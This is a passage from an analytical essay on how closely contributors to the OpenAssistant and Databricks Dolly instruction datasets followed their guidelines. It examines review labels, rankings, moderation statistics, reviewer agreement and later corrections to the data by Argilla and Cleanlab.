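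Rankings could enforce rules that peer review could not, because LAION told rankers to penalise replies without adequate warnings. How well this worked would depend on how the rankers who didn't know the rule chose. Suppose three rankers compare two replies that are identical except that one includes a disclaimer, and each ranker has a 30% chance of knowing and applying the disclaimer rule. If the other rankers choose at random, each ranker has a 65% chance of putting the reply with the disclaimer first, and the majority does so 72% of the time. If the others all prefer the shorter reply, the one with the disclaimer wins only 22% of the time.

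Replies that volunteers ranked below others stayed in the dataset. A low rank matters only if developers use the ranks, for example by training on the top reply alone, as the project did for one of its models. The published rank is the same whether the vote was unanimous or split.

### Moderators

Moderators handled messages that reviewers had flagged or users had reported on the website or Discord. They could delete a single message or everything a user had written, and they banned people who posted answers from ChatGPT. The software kept deleted messages but left them out of the training files. Kilcher and colleagues write that moderators acted "at their own discretion", and their paper describes no written criteria for deletion and no way to appeal.

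Moderating 35 languages was hard for a small team. LAION's *Translating messages in the browser for moderators*, a GitHub request from 25 February 2023, proposed a translate button for the moderation pages. The request is still open on GitHub, with nobody assigned to it. A moderator who didn't read Hungarian would have needed an outside translation tool or a colleague's help to judge a Hungarian message, so enforcement was probably weaker in languages with few moderators.

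### Points and the Trollboard

OpenAssistant could not withhold pay from volunteers who ignored the rules, so it relied partly on their wish for status. Volunteers earned points for each completed task, and writing an assistant reply earned more than writing a prompt. The points counted towards a personal level and towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues mention better access to interesting tasks only as a possible future reward.

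Volunteers had to wait for many of these points. An assistant reply could earn a lot more if other users later judged that it wasn't spam and ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if users agreed in marking it as spam or voting it down. This gave volunteers a reason to write well even when nobody was checking at the time, but it also rewarded whatever other volunteers liked. Their preferences probably matched the guidelines closely on accuracy and clarity, though a writer could earn fewer points by following an unpopular or little-known rule than by ignoring it.

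Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their contributions. It let a few moderators draw on the judgement of thousands of volunteers and look at everything a suspicious user had written. Kilcher and colleagues call it effective but give no figures, and they don't explain whether it adjusted for how much each person had contributed. If it didn't, the small group of power users who wrote much of the dataset would have risen up the list because they contributed more.

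Some evidence suggests that penalties based on consensus can hit the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several methods for filtering out unreliable annotators in subjective labelling tasks, and found that they often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. Beyond that point, every method moved the average label further from its true value. OpenAssistant's moderators could read a user's messages before acting, which should have protected many honest dissenters. But if a volunteer's medical disclaimers kept getting down-voted as tedious, a moderator would have to know the disclaimer rule to see that the volunteer was the one following it.

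## What does OpenAssistant's released data show about adherence?

The released data show that reviewers and moderators removed some spam and toxic text. They provide much less evidence of how often the remaining replies follow the guidelines. OpenAssistant published labels, ranks and automatic toxicity scores with the messages, but few of these relate to a particular rule. There also seems to be no published audit in which independent readers checked a sample of replies against each rule.

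### Which rules can an outsider check?

The table sorts some of OpenAssistant's rules by what a checker would need.

| What a checker needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only the released text | Write in the right language; avoid typos; name the programming language of a code block; don't resubmit a near copy of your own earlier prompt |
| Outside facts | Give accurate information; don't reveal private details about third parties; don't break German, UK or US law |
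| Judgement | Present common viewpoints fairly; be concise; warn adequately about dangers |
| Information missing from the data | Verify claims with credible sources; obey the law of your own country; read the guidelines first |

The rule about repeated prompts is in the top row because a program can use the anonymous user ID on every message to compare each person's prompts with one another.

Adherence is harder to measure for the medical disclaimer. A program can find every reply that contains "language model" and "professional", but an adherence rate also requires a count of the replies that should have had the disclaimer. Suppose 300 replies have one. An auditor who defines high-risk topics narrowly might find 500 replies that needed it and report 60% adherence, while another who includes questions about diet and exercise might find 1,500 and report 20%.

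Readers can't tell from the text whether a writer consulted a source, even when the writer cites one. In a conversation about photographing the night sky, one volunteer gave rough prices for a camera, a tripod and a tracking mount, and cited Wikipedia's article on astrophotography. A reader could check whether the article supports the prices, but not whether the volunteer had read it.

Volunteers broke even the easily checked rules in messages that passed review. One prompt in a conversation about monopsony, a market with a single buyer, spells the word "monospony". An accepted reply to the would-be astrophotographer recommends a "specificaly designed star catching camera". These cases show that reviewers didn't strictly enforce the ban on typos. A spell-checker run over the whole dataset could estimate how common typos are, at least in the larger languages.

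### One released record

In one conversation from February 2023, the opening prompt asks for a simple explanation of contrastive learning, a machine-learning technique. A volunteer writing as the assistant replied, "Can you write a formal letter to introduce Jeff Bezos to a customer?" The volunteer probably thought the task was to write a prompt. The record for this reply includes the following:

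| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Review | Accepted after 3 reviews |
| Deleted | No |
| Rank | 2, which is last of three because 0 is the top |
| Spam | 0.5, from 8 people |
| Bad reply | 1, from 6 people |
| Quality | 0.17, from 6 people |
| Wrong language | 0, from 3 people |
| Not appropriate | 0, from 2 people |
| Personal information, hate speech, sexual content | 0, from 1 person each |
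| Reactions | 15 thumbs-down and 3 red flags |
| Automatic toxicity score | 0.0007 |

All six people who answered the question about whether the message was a bad reply said it was, and four of the eight who answered the spam question called it spam. The software still accepted the message, and it remains in a finished tree. The record shows only three reviews, so most of the objections probably came from volunteers who labelled the message later on their own initiative, too late to affect acceptance. Its three red flags were also too few to trigger automatic deletion.

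A developer who kept every accepted, undeleted message would therefore train on this reply. Keeping only top-ranked replies would exclude it, because the rankers put it last, but filtering by toxicity score would not help, since the reply is polite.

Another volunteer, playing the user, then complained that Jeff Bezos had nothing to do with the question. The reply was another misplaced prompt, about managing stakeholders at work. Two of three reviewers labeled it spam and it failed review, which fits the earlier estimate that rejection required two objections.

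One contributor also wrote good and bad replies within hours of each other. In the monopsony conversation, this person gave an answer that reviewers rated 0.83 for quality. Later that day, the same person posted two irrelevant replies in the conversation, one about organising computer code and one about the descendants of the painter Bouguereau, and both passed review.

### What the moderation figures show

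The main published test of moderation compares deleted and retained messages. Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an automatic toxicity detector, on 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Of these, 3,422 had failed peer review or been removed by moderators, and the other 71,359 had been retained. Detoxify scores each message from 0 to 1 in each category, and the table shows the average scores as percentages.

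| Category | Deleted | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% |
| Obscenity | 1.965% | 0.574% |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% |
| Attack on an identity | 0.651% | 0.121% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% |

Kilcher and colleagues conclude that the moderation was effective. Deleted messages were about three to eight times as toxic on average as retained ones, depending on the category. But this doesn't show that moderation caught most of the toxic text, because there were about 21 times as many retained messages as deleted ones. If Detoxify gave every toxic message a score of 1 and every other message 0, the averages would mean that about 158 deleted messages and 705 retained ones were toxic, so moderation would have caught only 18% of the toxic messages.

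Detoxify gives graded scores, and it can score a harmless message highly because it quotes an insult. The 18% is therefore only an illustration, but it shows that most of the toxic text could have survived and still produced these averages. The sample also left out unfinished trees, presumably including those that moderators had halted, so it may have missed some of the worst messages.

The comparison offers almost no evidence about other rules. A courteous reply with a dangerous drug dose would get a low toxicity score whether or not anyone deleted it. The low average among deleted messages also suggests that most were deleted for reasons other than toxicity. Kilcher and colleagues mention inaccuracy, poor grammar and replies that were deleted along with the message above them, but don't say how common each reason was.

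They also compared Detoxify's scores with volunteers' labels for hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate" on 115,153 messages. Every label correlated with at least one Detoxify category, and vice versa. This suggests that volunteers and Detoxify flagged some of the same toxic messages, but at least one correlation is an easy standard to meet, and the comparison again covers only toxicity.

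### Two meanings of adherence

OpenAssistant's documents define adherence in two ways. When describing reviewing in their paper, Kilcher and colleagues use "guideline adherence" for a group of labels covering wrong language, personal information, hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate messages. The guidelines define the quality score as a measure of adherence. Nobody applied any of the paper's adherence labels to the Jeff Bezos reply, so it adheres fully by that measure, but its quality score is 0.17.

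The quality score is closer to what most people would mean by adherence, but the reviewers who gave it may have misunderstood the same rules as the writers. If neither the writer nor the reviewers know that a medical answer needs a disclaimer, an answer without one can get a perfect score despite breaking the rule.

A low score can be equally hard to interpret. In the monopsony conversation, a volunteer followed a long explanation with "Now explain it to a dog", and three reviewers gave this prompt an average quality of 0.25. The prompt makes a clear request and builds on the topic, as the guidelines ask. The reviewers may have applied the rule that prompts should reflect real-life needs, since few people would need such an explanation, or they may have disliked the joke.

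The "not appropriate" label, which officially marks a prompt with no clear request, is more clearly unreliable. In a Spanish conversation about the psychologist Jean Piaget, the user's last message is "excelente muchísimas gracias!" ("excellent, many thanks!"). It makes no request, but no reviewer marked it as not appropriate. Reviewers also gave it an average quality of 0.92, even though it lacks a comma and the opening exclamation mark that Spanish requires.

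The reviewers' reaction is sensible, because real users thank an assistant and a model should learn how to respond. But it means that a zero for "not appropriate" isn't good evidence that a prompt contains a request. A one isn't good evidence of toxicity either, since some reviewers may have followed the definition.

The "toxicity" and helpfulness labels could also mislead someone using the data. Records have both a "toxicity" rating from volunteers and a toxicity score from Detoxify. The volunteers' rating is apparently the rude-to-polite scale under another name, since the guidelines define no toxicity label. Volunteers also rated replies for helpfulness, which the guidelines tell them to value but never define as a separate scale.

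### Missing labels and missing messages

Many records lack some of the labels. In the contrastive learning conversation, a user asks what "pulling" and "pushing" mean in this kind of training. One reply explains them as ways of moving data between computers, which is a different subject. Four people rated its quality, averaging 0.63, but only one answered whether it was a bad reply, and that person said yes. The record has no labels for personal information, hate speech or sexual content.

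A missing label means that no reviewer answered the question. Labels could be missing because some questions were optional and because reviewers saw the full list of questions for only a tenth of prompters' replies. An analyst who replaced missing labels with zeros would report that reviewers had found no personal information when none of them had recorded a check.

The quality scores also leave out reviewers who skipped a reply, which LAION told them to do if they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. If ten people see an answer about tax law and seven skip it, the remaining three may be the best informed, or they may not realise how little they know. The data don't show whether their average is more or less trustworthy than one from all ten would be.

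Review removed messages, so a study of the finished trees would miss many of the failures. For its first release, OASST1, OpenAssistant put messages that had been deleted or had failed review into a separate spam file. According to OpenAssistant, the equivalent file for OASST2 has 19,296 messages, or 9.3% of all the messages that volunteers submitted or models generated. That percentage isn't quite a failure rate, because 4,319 opening prompts were still awaiting review. They must be counted either as accepted or as spam, since those two groups add up exactly to the total.

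OpenAssistant lists low quality and wrong language tags as frequent reasons for deletion. A message with the wrong language tag can still be good. For example, a helpful German answer written on the English version of the site would break the language rule but might follow every other rule.

OpenAssistant describes the main OASST2 file as free of spam and deleted messages, but its own statistics list 4,376 deleted messages among the file's 135,174. Only 129,517 messages were accepted, so another 1,281 apparently failed review without being deleted, like the misplaced prompt about stakeholders. Together, the deleted and failed messages make up 4.2% of the file. Developers who know about them can remove most of them by checking the deletion and review fields.

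The finished trees also contain far more messages in some languages than in others, so an audit of the main OASST2 file could reveal a lot about adherence in English but almost nothing about adherence in Korean. English and Spanish account for 69% of the file's messages. Volunteers submitted 1,635 messages in Korean, of which 24 are in finished trees, and 763 in Swedish, of which one is.

### Who wrote and judged the messages?

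Active volunteers had a fairly good opinion of one another's work. In the project's Discord survey, 160 of the 270 respondents (59%) agreed or strongly agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality, while 81 were neutral and 29 disagreed. The survey question didn't mention the guidelines, and the answers also reflect impressions of messages that never reached the finished trees.

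Kilcher and colleagues also report that a small number of power users wrote a significant proportion of the dataset, so one person's habits can look like a general trend. If a single volunteer wrote 500 medical answers without learning the disclaimer rule, an auditor would count 500 violations that all came from one misunderstanding. Auditors can avoid this by using the user IDs to count contributors as well as messages.

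In the same survey, 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues describe these as figures for annotators in general, but they cover only the 270 people who responded. The whole group of annotators may have been either more or less varied.

If the survey is roughly right, the effect would be greatest on rules that require judgement. A volunteer asked for two common views on parental leave or military service will probably choose from views they have heard, and reviewers of a similar age and background may not notice what is missing. Kilcher and colleagues suggest reducing such biases by drawing conversation topics from random Wikipedia pages. That would widen the range of topics, but the same people would still write and judge the answers.

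### How much did reviewers agree?

An adherence rate means little if careful readers can't agree on which replies follow the rule. The percentage of cases in which two readers agree is a misleading guide when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement expected if both people gave each answer as often as they did, but at random:

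$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers check whether 100 medical replies contain an adequate warning. They agree that 84 replies do and four don't, and they disagree about the other 12, with each reviewer saying yes to six of them. They agree 88% of the time, but because each said yes to 90 replies, they would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, or 82%, by chance. Kappa is therefore $(0.88-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.33$, and most of their agreement comes from both usually saying yes.

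Real annotation work produces similar numbers. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), a study of how to evaluate conversations automatically, people checked faults that GPT-4 had reported. They judged 86% of the reports correct, but average kappa was only 0.359. If two people each approve 86% of the reports, a kappa of 0.359 means they agree on about 85% of them, compared with 76% by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, suits OpenAssistant's data better because it allows for missing answers and different numbers of reviewers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 replies, with about five assessments each. Average agreement between one worker and the mean of the others was 0.320, even though the study included attention checks and asked workers to explain the problems they found. Spotting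 spam was an easier task for OpenAssistant's reviewers, but they probably didn't agree much more than these crowdworkers did when judging whether a warning was adequate.

Kilcher and colleagues don't report an agreement statistic for reviewers. Outsiders can partly calculate one, because multiplying the average of a yes-or-no label by the number of answers gives the number of people who said yes. Four of the eight people who answered the spam question for the Jeff Bezos reply said yes, so only 12 of the 28 possible pairs of people agree. All six people who answered whether it was a bad reply gave the same answer, so all 15 pairs agree.

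This doesn't usually work for the five-point quality scale. An average of 0.5 from three reviewers could mean that all three chose the middle point, or that one chose the bottom, one the middle and one the top. The published averages therefore hide much of the disagreement about quality, the label that is supposed to measure adherence.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

Reviewers may also disagree because the rules leave them room to. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this room "alignment discretion" and measure how people use it when choosing between two replies. They sort each pair of replies by what a list of principles implies:

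- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours one of the replies, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one reply and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either.

OpenAssistant's guidelines can produce all three. If two legal answers are identical except that one has the required disclaimer, the disclaimer rule favours the longer answer, while the concision rule arguably favours the shorter. If one answer is also wrong about the law, the accurate one should rank higher, because the guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. They don't prioritise the remaining rules, so a ranker who prefers a short answer to a well-caveated one may be using discretion rather than breaking the rules.

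Buyl and colleagues studied two public datasets of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair better fitted each of the 21 seed principles from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, people chose against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.0% for judgments of which reply was safer, 14.4% for overall preference and 20.0% for judgments of which reply was more helpful.

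Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles, so they may have had good reasons that the list left out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some of the pairs. GPT-4o's own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, since its own judgements had defined the consensus. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge the problem with using GPT-4o in this way. They also didn't test OpenAssistant's data, so their figures don't estimate how often OpenAssistant's rankers broke the rules.

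For OpenAssistant, the more useful part of Buyl and colleagues' method is how it handles conflicts between principles. For any two principles, they count how often people choose the reply favoured by one over the reply favoured by the other. Annotators of HH-RLHF gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful or obedient and to protecting free speech, though no principle took priority every time. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that repeated choices can reveal how people rank principles in practice, even when the official list doesn't rank them.

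OpenAssistant's ranks could support the same analysis. An auditor could collect pairs of equally accurate replies in which one has a proper warning and the other is shorter, then count how often the reply with the warning ranks higher. If it ranked higher in 30 of 100 pairs, that would mean volunteers were treating concision as more important than warnings. The auditor would still have to judge accuracy and adequacy independently.

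### What filtering can and cannot fix

Other developers have sometimes treated a rule as evidence that volunteers followed it. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning large models with less memory, introduced Guanaco, a chatbot trained on a variant of OASST1. The paper describes Guanaco as the only top model in its comparison not trained on proprietary data, because OpenAssistant's guidelines "explicitly forbid the use of GPT models". The prohibition makes AI-written text less likely, particularly since moderators banned people for posting it. But some accepted messages break other rules, so the prohibition alone doesn't show that the data contain no AI-written text.

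Developers can make the dataset follow the guidelines more closely by filtering it. Kilcher and colleagues trained one model only on top-ranked conversation threads, and the settings for another appear to keep the top two replies to each message. Filtering by rank removes the Jeff Bezos reply because other answers ranked above it. It is less useful for the reply about Bouguereau's descendants, which has no rank because there was no other ranked reply to compare it with. A developer who treats an only reply as the best reply would keep it.

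A minimum quality score would remove the Bouguereau reply, which four reviewers rated 0.125 on average. But it would keep a well-written medical answer that lacks a disclaimer if the reviewers didn't know the rule requiring one, and it could remove a good answer if reviewers found its disclaimer tedious. Combining the quality score with ranks would remove more of the obvious failures, but both come from the same community of volunteers.

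Measuring adherence to the disclaimer rule would require readers who know the rule. If two of them checked 400 randomly chosen replies to medical questions, the sampling error would be at most about plus or minus five percentage points at 95% confidence. They would have to decide in advance which questions counted as medical and report how often they disagreed. They would also have to take no more than one reply from each contributor, so that a few prolific writers did not determine the result.

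## What did Databricks tell its employees, and does the Dolly data follow it?

Databricks gave its employees far fewer rules than OpenAssistant gave its volunteers. In the dataset card, which accompanies the records, Databricks calls its guidelines "succinct by design". The company wanted employees to complete as many tasks as possible and accepted that they might follow the instructions less rigorously as a result. It warns users of the data about this with the phrase "Caveat emptor" ("let the buyer beware").

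### The instructions

Databricks gave employees a brief description of each task and some examples of typical prompts. It told them not to use generative AI for either the instruction or the response, and to avoid information from the web, except from Wikipedia in some categories. In its launch post for Dolly 2.0, Databricks wrote that every answer had to be original, because text copied from ChatGPT or a website would contaminate the dataset.

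The post describes seven tasks, paraphrased here with its examples:

| Category | What the employee had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open question answering | Answer from knowledge of the world, sometimes with no clear-cut answer | Why do people like comedy films? |
| Closed question answering | Answer using only a reference passage | The ratio of protons to neutrons in a nucleus, from a paragraph about the atom |
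| Information extraction | Copy a paragraph from Wikipedia and pull facts out of it | Names, weights or other measurements |
| Summarization | Condense a passage from Wikipedia | A short summary |
| Brainstorming | Think of a range of possibilities | Fun things to do with friends this weekend |
| Classification | Sort items into classes, or judge a property of a short text | Animal, mineral or vegetable; the mood of a film review |
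| Creative writing | Write something imaginative | A poem or a love letter |

The card mentions an eighth category for free-form requests, which seems to be the one labeled "general_qa" in the released file. It overlaps with open question answering. "What is a verb?" is categorized as open question answering and "what is REST API" as general_qa. Both ask for a definition, so an auditor could hardly tell which employee had chosen the wrong category.

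At first, employees answered only questions they had written themselves. Halfway through, Databricks let them also answer colleagues' questions. They had to rephrase the question first, and could choose only those they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly.

This was a sensible way to avoid wrong answers, but it also let employees skip colleagues' questions they couldn't answer, and they had little reason to write difficult ones themselves. The data does contain some expressions of uncertainty, such as a response that begins by explaining that no one knows when people first made the wheel. But that is a fact about the historical evidence, and a model could learn to repeat it without learning to recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

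### Harmful requests, warnings and opinions

The general rules in the card and the task descriptions in the launch post don't cover harmful requests, dangerous advice or personal opinions, and they don't tell employees to add disclaimers. An employee could have answered the earlier question about ibuprofen and paracetamol with "Yes, they work differently, so go ahead" without violating these instructions.

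Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, gave a reason for caring less about such matters. He told Tech Brew that most customers had specific business uses in mind, which were very different from a consumer chatbot that anyone could use. That may be true of the customers, but the employees also wrote about pets, exercise and television, and the licence let anyone use the result in a consumer product.

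Employees often behaved sensibly without a rule. Asked whether lilies are safe for cats, one replied that they are toxic and don't belong in a house with a cat. Questions of taste produced less consistent answers, as these records from the Databricks file show:

| Request | How the response handles it |
|---|---|
| Is PlayStation or Xbox best? | It depends on the gamer's preferences, and PlayStation is slightly ahead technically |
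| What is your favourite *Calvin and Hobbes* strip? | Praises the comic and says that preferences vary, without naming a strip |
| What is the best TV series in the world? | *Dexter*, because it is so exciting |

The *Dexter* answer would have broken OpenAssistant's guidelines, which required at least two common viewpoints when a user wanted the assistant's opinion. Databricks' rules didn't settle whether such an answer was acceptable. A model trained on all three records gets one example of giving a confident personal opinion and two of avoiding one, with no principle connecting them.

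Databricks also had no known rule like OpenAssistant's ban on requests that the assistant would have to refuse. Employees could therefore write a harmful request and demonstrate a good refusal, but Databricks didn't suggest this in any of its seven task descriptions.

### A contest with a nightly leaderboard

Databricks knew that OpenAI had used about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT, and it wanted a similar number from its own employees. Because the employees were busy, it set up a contest with a large award for the top 20 contributors. The company doubted that it would reach 10,000 records, but with a nightly leaderboard it collected more than 15,000 within a week.

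In an interview for Latent Space's *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30*, Mike Conover, an engineer who worked on Dolly, said his team put the tasks into Google Forms to get started as quickly as possible. He said Ghodsi then emailed thousands of employees twice a day to urge them to take part.

The launch post says more than 5,000 employees wrote the dataset, and it gives the same figure for the whole workforce. It seems unlikely that nearly everyone contributed, even with the chief executive sending two emails a day. If they did, the average would be three records each.

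Databricks hasn't published the formula for the leaderboard. If it counted records, employees had a strong reason to choose quick tasks. An employee could have written the question "Which Dutch artist painted 'Girl with a Pearl Earring'?" and its one-word response, "Vermeer", in under a minute. The dataset also has a four-paragraph answer on how to build a campfire, which would have earned the same credit under such a formula despite taking much longer to write.

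Some records look like the work of someone who had found an efficient method. Within about a hundred records of the Databricks file, three requests follow the same template:

- Identify which instrument is string or percussion: Cantaro, Gudok
- Identify which instrument is string or woodwind: Panduri, Zurna
- Identify which instrument is string or percussion: Kpanlogo, Shamisen

The answers are correct, and no published rule prohibits templates. But a model learns less about classification from each new pair of instruments than it would from a new kind of problem.

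Conover thought employees had good reasons not to abuse the contest. He told Latent Space that they were writing for their own company and wanted the data to be useful, "not just a performance of usefulness". He acknowledged that a few heavy contributors wrote a disproportionate amount, though he would expect a greater imbalance from an open call on the internet. His argument is plausible, since employees, unlike anonymous volunteers who could leave, had colleagues and a reputation to think about. But it applies better to deliberate abuse than to haste, which a twice-daily email from the boss would tend to encourage.

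How hard a task was probably also affected what people wrote. Conover said good summarization data was hard to collect because the writer has to read a long text and think about it, but he could pick out the names in a Wikipedia passage while watching television.

### Was there any review before release?

Databricks doesn't describe anyone approving or rejecting finished records. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the process encouraged employees to "tweak" their colleagues' examples, which sounds like peer review. In the card's narrower account, employees could rephrase a colleague's question and then answer it. If Ghodsi meant this option, employees improved one another's questions, but perhaps nobody else read the answers.

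The released records support the narrower reading. In three of them, the response was identical to the instruction, and in another 128 it was identical to the reference passage. A program can find these in seconds by comparing two columns, so Databricks evidently hadn't run that check. A human reviewer would also have noticed them, unless the review covered only a small sample.

### The official corrections

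Databricks dealt with these cases in its Hugging Face repository. In *Fix lines with duplicated response*, the contributor srowen deleted the three records with identical instructions and responses, judging them not "useful or salvageable". For the other 128, srowen removed the reference passage and changed the category to open question answering, reasoning that all of them were plausibly questions.

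This fixed the format but may have hidden a breach of the rules. An employee who put the same text in both boxes could have pasted their own answer twice by mistake, or could have copied a Wikipedia passage and submitted it as the answer, although answers had to be original. With the passage gone, the record looks like an ordinary question that an employee answered from general knowledge.

Other responses in the Databricks file certainly contain copied text. The response to "Who is Thomas Jefferson?" opens with the same text as its reference passage, including the dates in brackets. The response to a question about the British Virgin Islands also opens with the text of its reference passage. The Wikipedia exception allowed employees to use such passages as source material, and both records include the passage, so readers can see where the text came from.

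Another correction removed Wikipedia's reference marks. The card had advised users to delete numbers such as "[42]" themselves, and Databricks later prepared a version of the file without marks such as "[1]" and "[a]". A model trained on text with these marks might learn to put footnote numbers in its answers without any footnotes.

Databricks took several attempts to correct the data. Its change history shows that it deleted the data file, put the original back, and uploaded and withdrew a new version twice before adding one with "recent fixes". A member of its team opened and closed the request *restore original* (matthayes, 2023) on 4 May, about three weeks after the release. Databricks had already trained Dolly 2.0 by then, so the model was presumably trained on the uncorrected records, as was any outside model whose developer downloaded the file early.

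One further deletion is less well documented. According to the description of *databricks-dolly-15k-ja-scored*, a Japanese translation by sakusakumura, the original dataset also lost one record with discriminatory content. This is second-hand, and the description appears to mix up which fields the other corrections affected. However, a copy of the dataset on the code-hosting site DagsHub has 15,015 records, while a later one, Hugging Face's *databricks-databricks-dolly-15k*, has 15,011. The three deletions by srowen and the discriminatory record would account for the difference of four.

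### Errors that remained

The official corrections concerned the form of the records. Mistakes of fact are harder to find with a simple program, though readers can easily spot some of them. In the Databricks file, one response says William I of the Netherlands became king of Holland in 1806, but it was Louis Bonaparte, Napoleon's brother. Another describes a polygon as "single dimensional", though it has two dimensions.

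Other responses are true but don't answer the request. Someone asked how to contribute to Spark, the open-source data-processing software that Databricks' founders created. The response is that Spark is open source and anyone can contribute to it, though Databricks probably had more employees who could explain how than almost any other company.

The data-quality company Cleanlab lists more errors in *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, by He, Garg and Mueller. One record gives Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil, which has been Brasília since 1960. In another, the reference passage gives the birth years of four people named Liebers, and the question is which of them was born first. The response is Mario, born in 1960, although Matthias was born in 1958. This clearly breaches the instructions for the closed question task, because the passage contained everything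 the employee needed.

In several classification records, the instruction omits the items to classify and the response is only an unsorted list. One instruction asks for a list of states to be sorted by time zone, and the response is "California, Oregon, Connecticut, Washington, Texas, Hawaii". He et al. found a similar record about superheroes, and the Databricks file has one about primary and secondary colours. Employees most likely typed the list into the answer box by mistake. A model trained on these records learns from each one to respond to a classification task by listing items without classifying them.

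He and colleagues also found a Dutch text in a dataset whose card lists the language as American English. The text begins by explaining that Good Friday is the Friday before Easter. It may not be an error, since an employee might have asked for an explanation in Dutch, but a developer who wants an English-only model would still want to know about it.

These examples show that the short instructions and the lack of review let obvious mistakes through. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because Cleanlab looked for the worst records. Nobody seems to have published a careful human check of a random sample.

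### Argilla's correction project

Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, set up a project to correct the dataset by hand and wrote its own guidelines for it. Correctors saw the category, instruction, reference passage and response, and supplied a final version of each text. They could leave a text unchanged if it was fine, or discard a record if they weren't sure about it.

All the texts had to be clear and contain "real information". Responses also had to be as complete but concise as possible and make sense with the other fields. The guidelines contain no explicit instruction to look up facts, so a corrector could approve an answer naming William I as king of Holland because it is clear and concise and fits the question.

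Argilla also handled categories differently from Databricks. When srowen found records that didn't fit their categories, the fix was to change the category. Argilla told its correctors to keep the category and rewrite the instruction to match. Under that rule, a corrector might rewrite the *Dexter* record, which is labeled brainstorming, to ask for ten great television series. That would make it a better brainstorming record, but it would no longer show what the Databricks employee had asked.

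Argilla's tutorial loads a version of the dataset with the original instruction, passage and response next to the curated ones, so anyone can count the records the correctors changed and read the changes. That count would measure how closely the original records followed Argilla's standards, which overlap with Databricks' instructions but are stricter about clarity and concision.

### Cleanlab's automatic filter

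Cleanlab took a quicker approach, with a tool that uses a language model to estimate, from 0 to 1, how much to trust a given response to a given request. According to He and colleagues, the score reflects both aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when the request leaves the answer open, and epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A low score can therefore mean that the response is wrong, that the question is vague, or that the model lacks that knowledge.

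Other scores measure personal information, informal writing, foreign or garbled text, and toxic language. In Cleanlab's *databricks-dolly-15k-cleanset*, a record passes the suggested filter only if it meets all five conditions:

| Score | Condition for keeping the record |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Above 0.5 |
| Personal information | Below 0.4 |
| Informal writing | Below 0.6 |
| Not English | Below 0.8 |
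| Toxic language | Below 0.95 |

A record that fails one of these conditions may still be good. Cleanlab sells the tool, so it has an interest in finding problems. Its trustworthiness score also measures disagreement with a model, and the model may be wrong.

He and colleagues give four records as examples of factual errors, but two are more complicated than the paper suggests. In one, the question is "When does the world celebrate Hindi diwas every year?" The employee answered 10 January, which He and colleagues correct to 14 September. India celebrates Hindi Diwas, or Hindi Day, on 14 September, the anniversary of a 1949 decision to make Hindi an official language, but World Hindi Day is on 10 January. Because the question is about the world, the employee's answer is the better one, though someone who read "the world" loosely could defend 14 September.

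The tool gave this correct answer a score of 0.027, and gave 0.175 to a response that lists the Siberian Husky under both birds and dogs. A developer who reviewed the lowest scores first would therefore have reached the correct answer first.

The second complicated record credits the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont with inventing the aeroplane. The correction by He and colleagues instead credits the Wright brothers, who first flew in 1903. Most historians would agree with the correction. Many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont because his 1906 aeroplane took off in public on its own wheels, whereas the Wrights had launched theirs from a rail. The record is right that he flew in France in 1906, but it presents a minority answer to a well-known dispute as settled. A better response would have mentioned both claims.

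He and colleagues also miss an error in a record they flag. An employee sorted some animals into mammals and reptiles and wrote "snack" for "snake". The suggested correction fixes the spelling but leaves cockroaches and caterpillars, which are insects, among the reptiles. The request itself was faulty because it offered no category for insects.

The same caution applies to the other scores. The examples of toxic language are a furious speech against people who pour the milk before the cereal and a letter that opens "Dear Drooling Moron". Both are plainly jokes, and the toxicity score alone wouldn't remove either, because the threshold is high, at 0.95. The examples of personal information include the telephone number 123-456-7890 and addresses at "somecompany.com". These look invented, so they don't contradict Databricks' statement that, to its knowledge, the data identifies no private person.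 The filter would still remove them, since both score 0.5.

Removing informal writing could even make the data less useful. The examples include the question "Wat id DNA annotation?", and real users often type questions like that. If the response is good, a model can learn from the record how to answer a carelessly written request. A developer would do better to apply the informality score only to responses.

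The tool is still useful, because it found the wrong capital, the missing lists and the confused birth dates without anyone reading all 15,000 records. Its scores work well for choosing which records a person should check, but less well for deciding which to delete unread.

### What the missing fields hide

Databricks published no writer IDs, dates, review labels or competing answers with the Dolly records. OpenAssistant published an anonymous ID with each message, so Databricks could have included IDs and still protected its employees' privacy.

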